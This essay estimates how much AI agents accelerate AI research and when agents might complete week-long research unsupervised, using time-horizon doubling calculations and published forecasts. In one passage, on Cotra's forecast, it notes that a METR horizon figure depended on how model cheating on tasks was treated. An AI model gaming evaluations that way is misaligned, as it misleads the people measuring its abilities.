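A researcher might have a 40-hour project that requires 24 hours of engineering and 16 hours of choosing experiments and judging results. If agents let her do the engineering eight times as fast, it takes three hours and the whole project takes 19. She then works 2.1 times as fast, even though the agents have completed none of her projects. Choosing experiments and judging results now takes 84% of her time, up from 40%. Even if the engineering took no time at all, she would work only 2.5 times as fast as she did without agents.

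The hours are invented, but the factor of eight matches a figure from Anthropic, which reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. He assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

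Agents can also help when most of their attempts fail, if each attempt takes little effort. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has a 10% chance of working and the chances are independent, trying ten gives a 65% chance of at least one success, though the researcher still has to recognise which result is real.

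OpenAI's staff value AI assistance highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. When asked separately about headcount, the median respondent would give up 40%. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These results don't imply that an agent could do the job alone.

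The amount of agent work is also a poor measure of autonomy. By October, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. This is run time, so it includes failed attempts and work that people later corrected. Two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during peak use, so one person could accumulate several agent-days in an afternoon without leaving any agent alone for long.

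Staff estimates of their own productivity need even more caution. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Individual gains also may not speed up the company by the same factor, because researchers may have to wait for computing power or for one another's decisions. METR estimates that the gain for Anthropic as a whole is about twofold.

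In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam distinguishes productivity gains for human researchers from growing AI autonomy. He sees real progress in the first and in powerful models training smaller ones, but as of October 2026 he had seen no clear evidence of the more autonomous kinds of self-improvement.

OpenAI's results suggest that heavy use of agents does not always visibly double the pace of progress. Its internal index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured across the field since late 2024. TechRadar cautions that the two indices use different benchmarks. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace, but neither of these figures does that for OpenAI, so OpenAI may have sped up by more than the small difference suggests.

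## How to estimate when week-long research will be done without supervision

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a short formula gives the wait until they reach any chosen length:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target length / current length)

The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target horizon to the current one. A working week is 40 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon needs log₂(40/16), or about 1.3, doublings to reach it. That takes about five months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about nine months at seven months per doubling, roughly the rate since 2019.

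The table starts from four time horizons. Two are for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's software tasks: at least 16 hours at 50% success and, according to Naam, about four hours at 80%. The other two are the rough estimates for research work inside OpenAI, based on the success rates OpenAI reported for October.

| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings to 40 hours | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
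|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, 50% success | 16 h, April 2026 | 1.3 | 5 months (September 2026) | 9 months (January 2027) |
| METR's software tasks, 80% success | 4 h, April 2026 | 3.3 | 12 months (April 2027) | 23 months (March 2028) |
| Research work at OpenAI, 50% success | 2.2 h, October 2026 | 4.2 | 15 months (January 2028) | 29 months (March 2029) |
| Research work at OpenAI, 80% success | 16 min, October 2026 | 7.2 | 26 months (December 2028) | 51 months (January 2031) |

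The slower doubling time roughly doubles the wait in every row. The wait in the last row is more than five times as long as in the first. The required success rate and the kind of work therefore affect the date more than the doubling time does.

The earliest date has already passed, and because 16 hours is only a lower limit, a model with a 50% chance of completing week-long software tasks may have arrived even earlier. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's benchmark index, so his estimate is no more direct than the one in the table.

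Both OpenAI rows use doubling times from METR's software tasks. OpenAI's own figures for March and October imply that the 50% horizon doubles every five months and the 80% horizon every 19 months. At those rates, the 50% horizon would reach a week in July 2028, while the 80% horizon would take more than 11 years, reaching a week in 2038.

The 2038 date is very sensitive to small changes in the success rates, because they move the 80% horizon so much. If the success rate on October's four-to-eight-hour tasks were 30% instead of 35%, the wait would be 29 months. If it were 40%, the 80% horizon would have shrunk since March and would never reach a week.

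The target task length is also uncertain. If a week's work for an employee who already knows the project counts as 200 hours by METR's measure, the first two rows need another 2.3 doublings, which adds eight months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one. From any starting point, a month-long task takes about two more doublings than a week-long one, which adds seven months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one.

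METR made a projection of this kind in March 2025, for a horizon of one month. It randomly altered its data 10,000 times for each source of error and found that the projected date was not especially sensitive to any of them. This check can't detect a change in the trend itself, though METR did note that progress might have sped up in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. From there, the horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2029 if it doubled every seven months, or in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

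### Reasons the trend might steepen

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the wait for reliable research (the last row of the table) falls from 26 months to 19. If each later doubling takes 10% more time, the wait rises to 36 months. Either change moves the date for even odds on software tasks (the first row) by only a few days.

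If doublings keep getting shorter in this way, AI systems will reach horizons of any length within 36 months. Forecasters call such growth superexponential. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how much of it to expect, which can lead to vastly different predictions. All three work at the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress.

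The main reason to expect shorter doubling times is that AI already speeds up the research that produces its successors, so a better model brings the next one sooner. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, mostly because of AI. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. METR is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

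Halving the 3.6-month doubling time because of METR's estimate would be a mistake. METR published that figure in November 2026, so it already reflects some of the progress since October 2025. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. And the estimate covers well-specified tasks. At OpenAI, where researchers also rely heavily on agents, the 50% horizon on real work took about five months to double. However, Infobae reports that METR warned its estimate could be too low if companies automate more of their research and progress speeds up further.

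Horizons could also grow faster once they pass a certain length, if very long tasks require few skills that shorter ones don't. Cotra observes that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and companies almost always divide projects that take years of work. She suggests that if agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project and assign parts of it to others. Together they might make steady progress on a project of any size.

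Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that people can do without understanding the whole might take two months. Her one candidate for a task that takes a year is a mathematician working on a hard conjecture, and research is often more like that than like building an online shop. METR counts work as one long task only if it can't be divided this way. Agents could therefore finish month-long software projects while their time horizon on indivisible work remains much shorter.

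### Reasons the trend might flatten

Companies achieved much of their recent progress by devoting more computing power to reinforcement learning, but its share of the total can't grow forever. A company that raises the share tenfold, from 5% to 50%, can then at most double it. After that, reinforcement learning can expand only as fast as total computing power. If doubling times then returned to seven months, the later dates in the table would be the better estimates.

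METR's findings at Anthropic are the best available reply to this argument. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration there, so progress may depend less on computing power than the argument assumes. METR also expected no serious shortage of computing power for 12 months, but that period ends in October 2027, before any of the dates for research work at OpenAI.

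Cost could slow progress before computing power runs out. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR measured it on the NanoGPT Speedrun. METR concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, with most of that time spent on ideas that fail. This costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

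METR then let six AI models try to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The six expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, which would pay for 22 hours of a person's time at the same hourly rate. A 40-hour week would cost $6,000, so on this evidence it was still cheaper to have a person do a week of such research.

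METR stresses that its estimate of human costs is very uncertain. The agents also started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, so the easy gains were gone. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better than their predecessors, and newer models may do better still. More importantly, Amodei's test sets no price limit, so an agent that does a week of research for $50,000 passes even if few companies would pay that much.

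In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at public prices, 62% more than in September. At $150 an hour, that would pay for 16 hours of human work. Such growth can't last, since another year at the same monthly rate would bring the figure to nearly $800,000 a day. If longer horizons depend on spending more on each task, their growth will have to slow when budget growth does.

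The third obstacle is that longer tasks give a model less feedback to learn from. In 1,000 hours of reinforcement learning, a model can make 1,000 attempts at a task that takes it an hour, but only 25 at one that takes 40 hours. Long attempts are also harder to learn from, because a failure may come from any of hundreds of decisions. In research, feedback is delayed further when nobody can tell for weeks whether a result holds.

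Companies can partly get around this problem. Agents usually work faster than people, so a task that takes a person 40 hours may take an agent only a few. Trainers can also reward intermediate progress, and a model may learn to plan and correct itself on shorter tasks, then use those skills on longer ones. METR's finding that some capabilities kept improving exponentially on the much longer tasks of TH2 suggests that scarce feedback has not yet stopped progress on checkable work. The concern remains open for research, since Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have accelerated recently as it has elsewhere.

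### What forecasters expect, and of what

Published forecasts are hard to compare because they rarely concern the same milestone. OpenAI wants to build an AI researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying that this system should "further progress on deep learning and alignment", and that the company is "making strong progress" towards it. This goal doesn't specify a task length, success rate or limit on human help. If it meant a 50% success rate on week-long research tasks, OpenAI's workplace horizon would have to double about every four months from October 2026, or every two and a third months for an 80% success rate.

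The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts the arrival of the "automated coder", when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he now thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. The lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated doubling time of four months.

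He also seems to assume in his forecast that the trend will steepen. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February 2026. Reaching a year of work would take 11 more doublings, which at a steady four months each would take until autumn 2029.

By August, Lifland and colleagues considered time horizons a weak basis for such forecasts. They didn't know which horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, an increase from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling.

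The group's most dramatic forecast followed METR's report on Anthropic. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. It could almost certainly do week-long projects unsupervised, so week-long research should arrive by the same date or sooner. The group used several methods, including these:

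| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate AI's research taste, the skill of picking promising ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much staff say AI multiplies their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the growing speed-up for each point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
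| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates rest on overlapping evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their single biggest source. They take it to mean that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, but METR would not have been surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast from all causes combined. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, it would make progress 1.24 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of the 1.7 figure below 4%. They concluded that the model had been wrong, but it is equally reasonable to suspect that the measurement was partly wrong, especially since most of the supporting evidence is secret.

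In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that Lifland's own median had been about 2030. thezvi also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Todd extrapolates Anthropic's figures for the research that Claude leads and finds near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. But people supervise the work behind those figures, so the extrapolation does not give a date for unsupervised research.

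Most of these forecasters belong to one community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this community is small and that others fiercely contest its premises. One sceptic of a rapid takeoff wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who takes the danger very seriously, agreed that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

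Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of research task that agents can do at work by a factor of more than 100, while the AI Futures Project finds that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be right, because agents that rarely finish a long task alone may still speed up a company's researchers a great deal. Naam points out that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take two years at 3.6 months each, but he does not expect the length of task that agents can do at work to grow that fast.

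### How Cotra's forecast for 2026 has fared

In January, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15 hours and the same chance that it would be over 40. Her forecast is easier to score than most because it includes a measure, a date and a range.

When Cotra revisited her forecast in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours. It solved four of them reliably and the other ten at least once. She found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

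The evidence since then mostly supports her. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of "at least 16 hours" passed the bottom of her range in the spring. From there, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give about 80 hours by the end of December, and even a seven-month doubling time would give 37. A strict scorer would still wait, because METR's standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was only 11.3 hours, though it depended on how METR treated cheating, and TH1.1 can't reliably measure a horizon of 24 hours.

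Her error came mainly from the doubling time. She started from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and assumed growth slightly faster than the long-run trend, with one doubling every five or six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, she would have forecast more than 60 hours from the same starting point.

In March she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To get there from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it would have to double about every three and a half months, almost exactly the rate METR reported in November. She also warned that METR might struggle to create software tasks long enough to test her guess.
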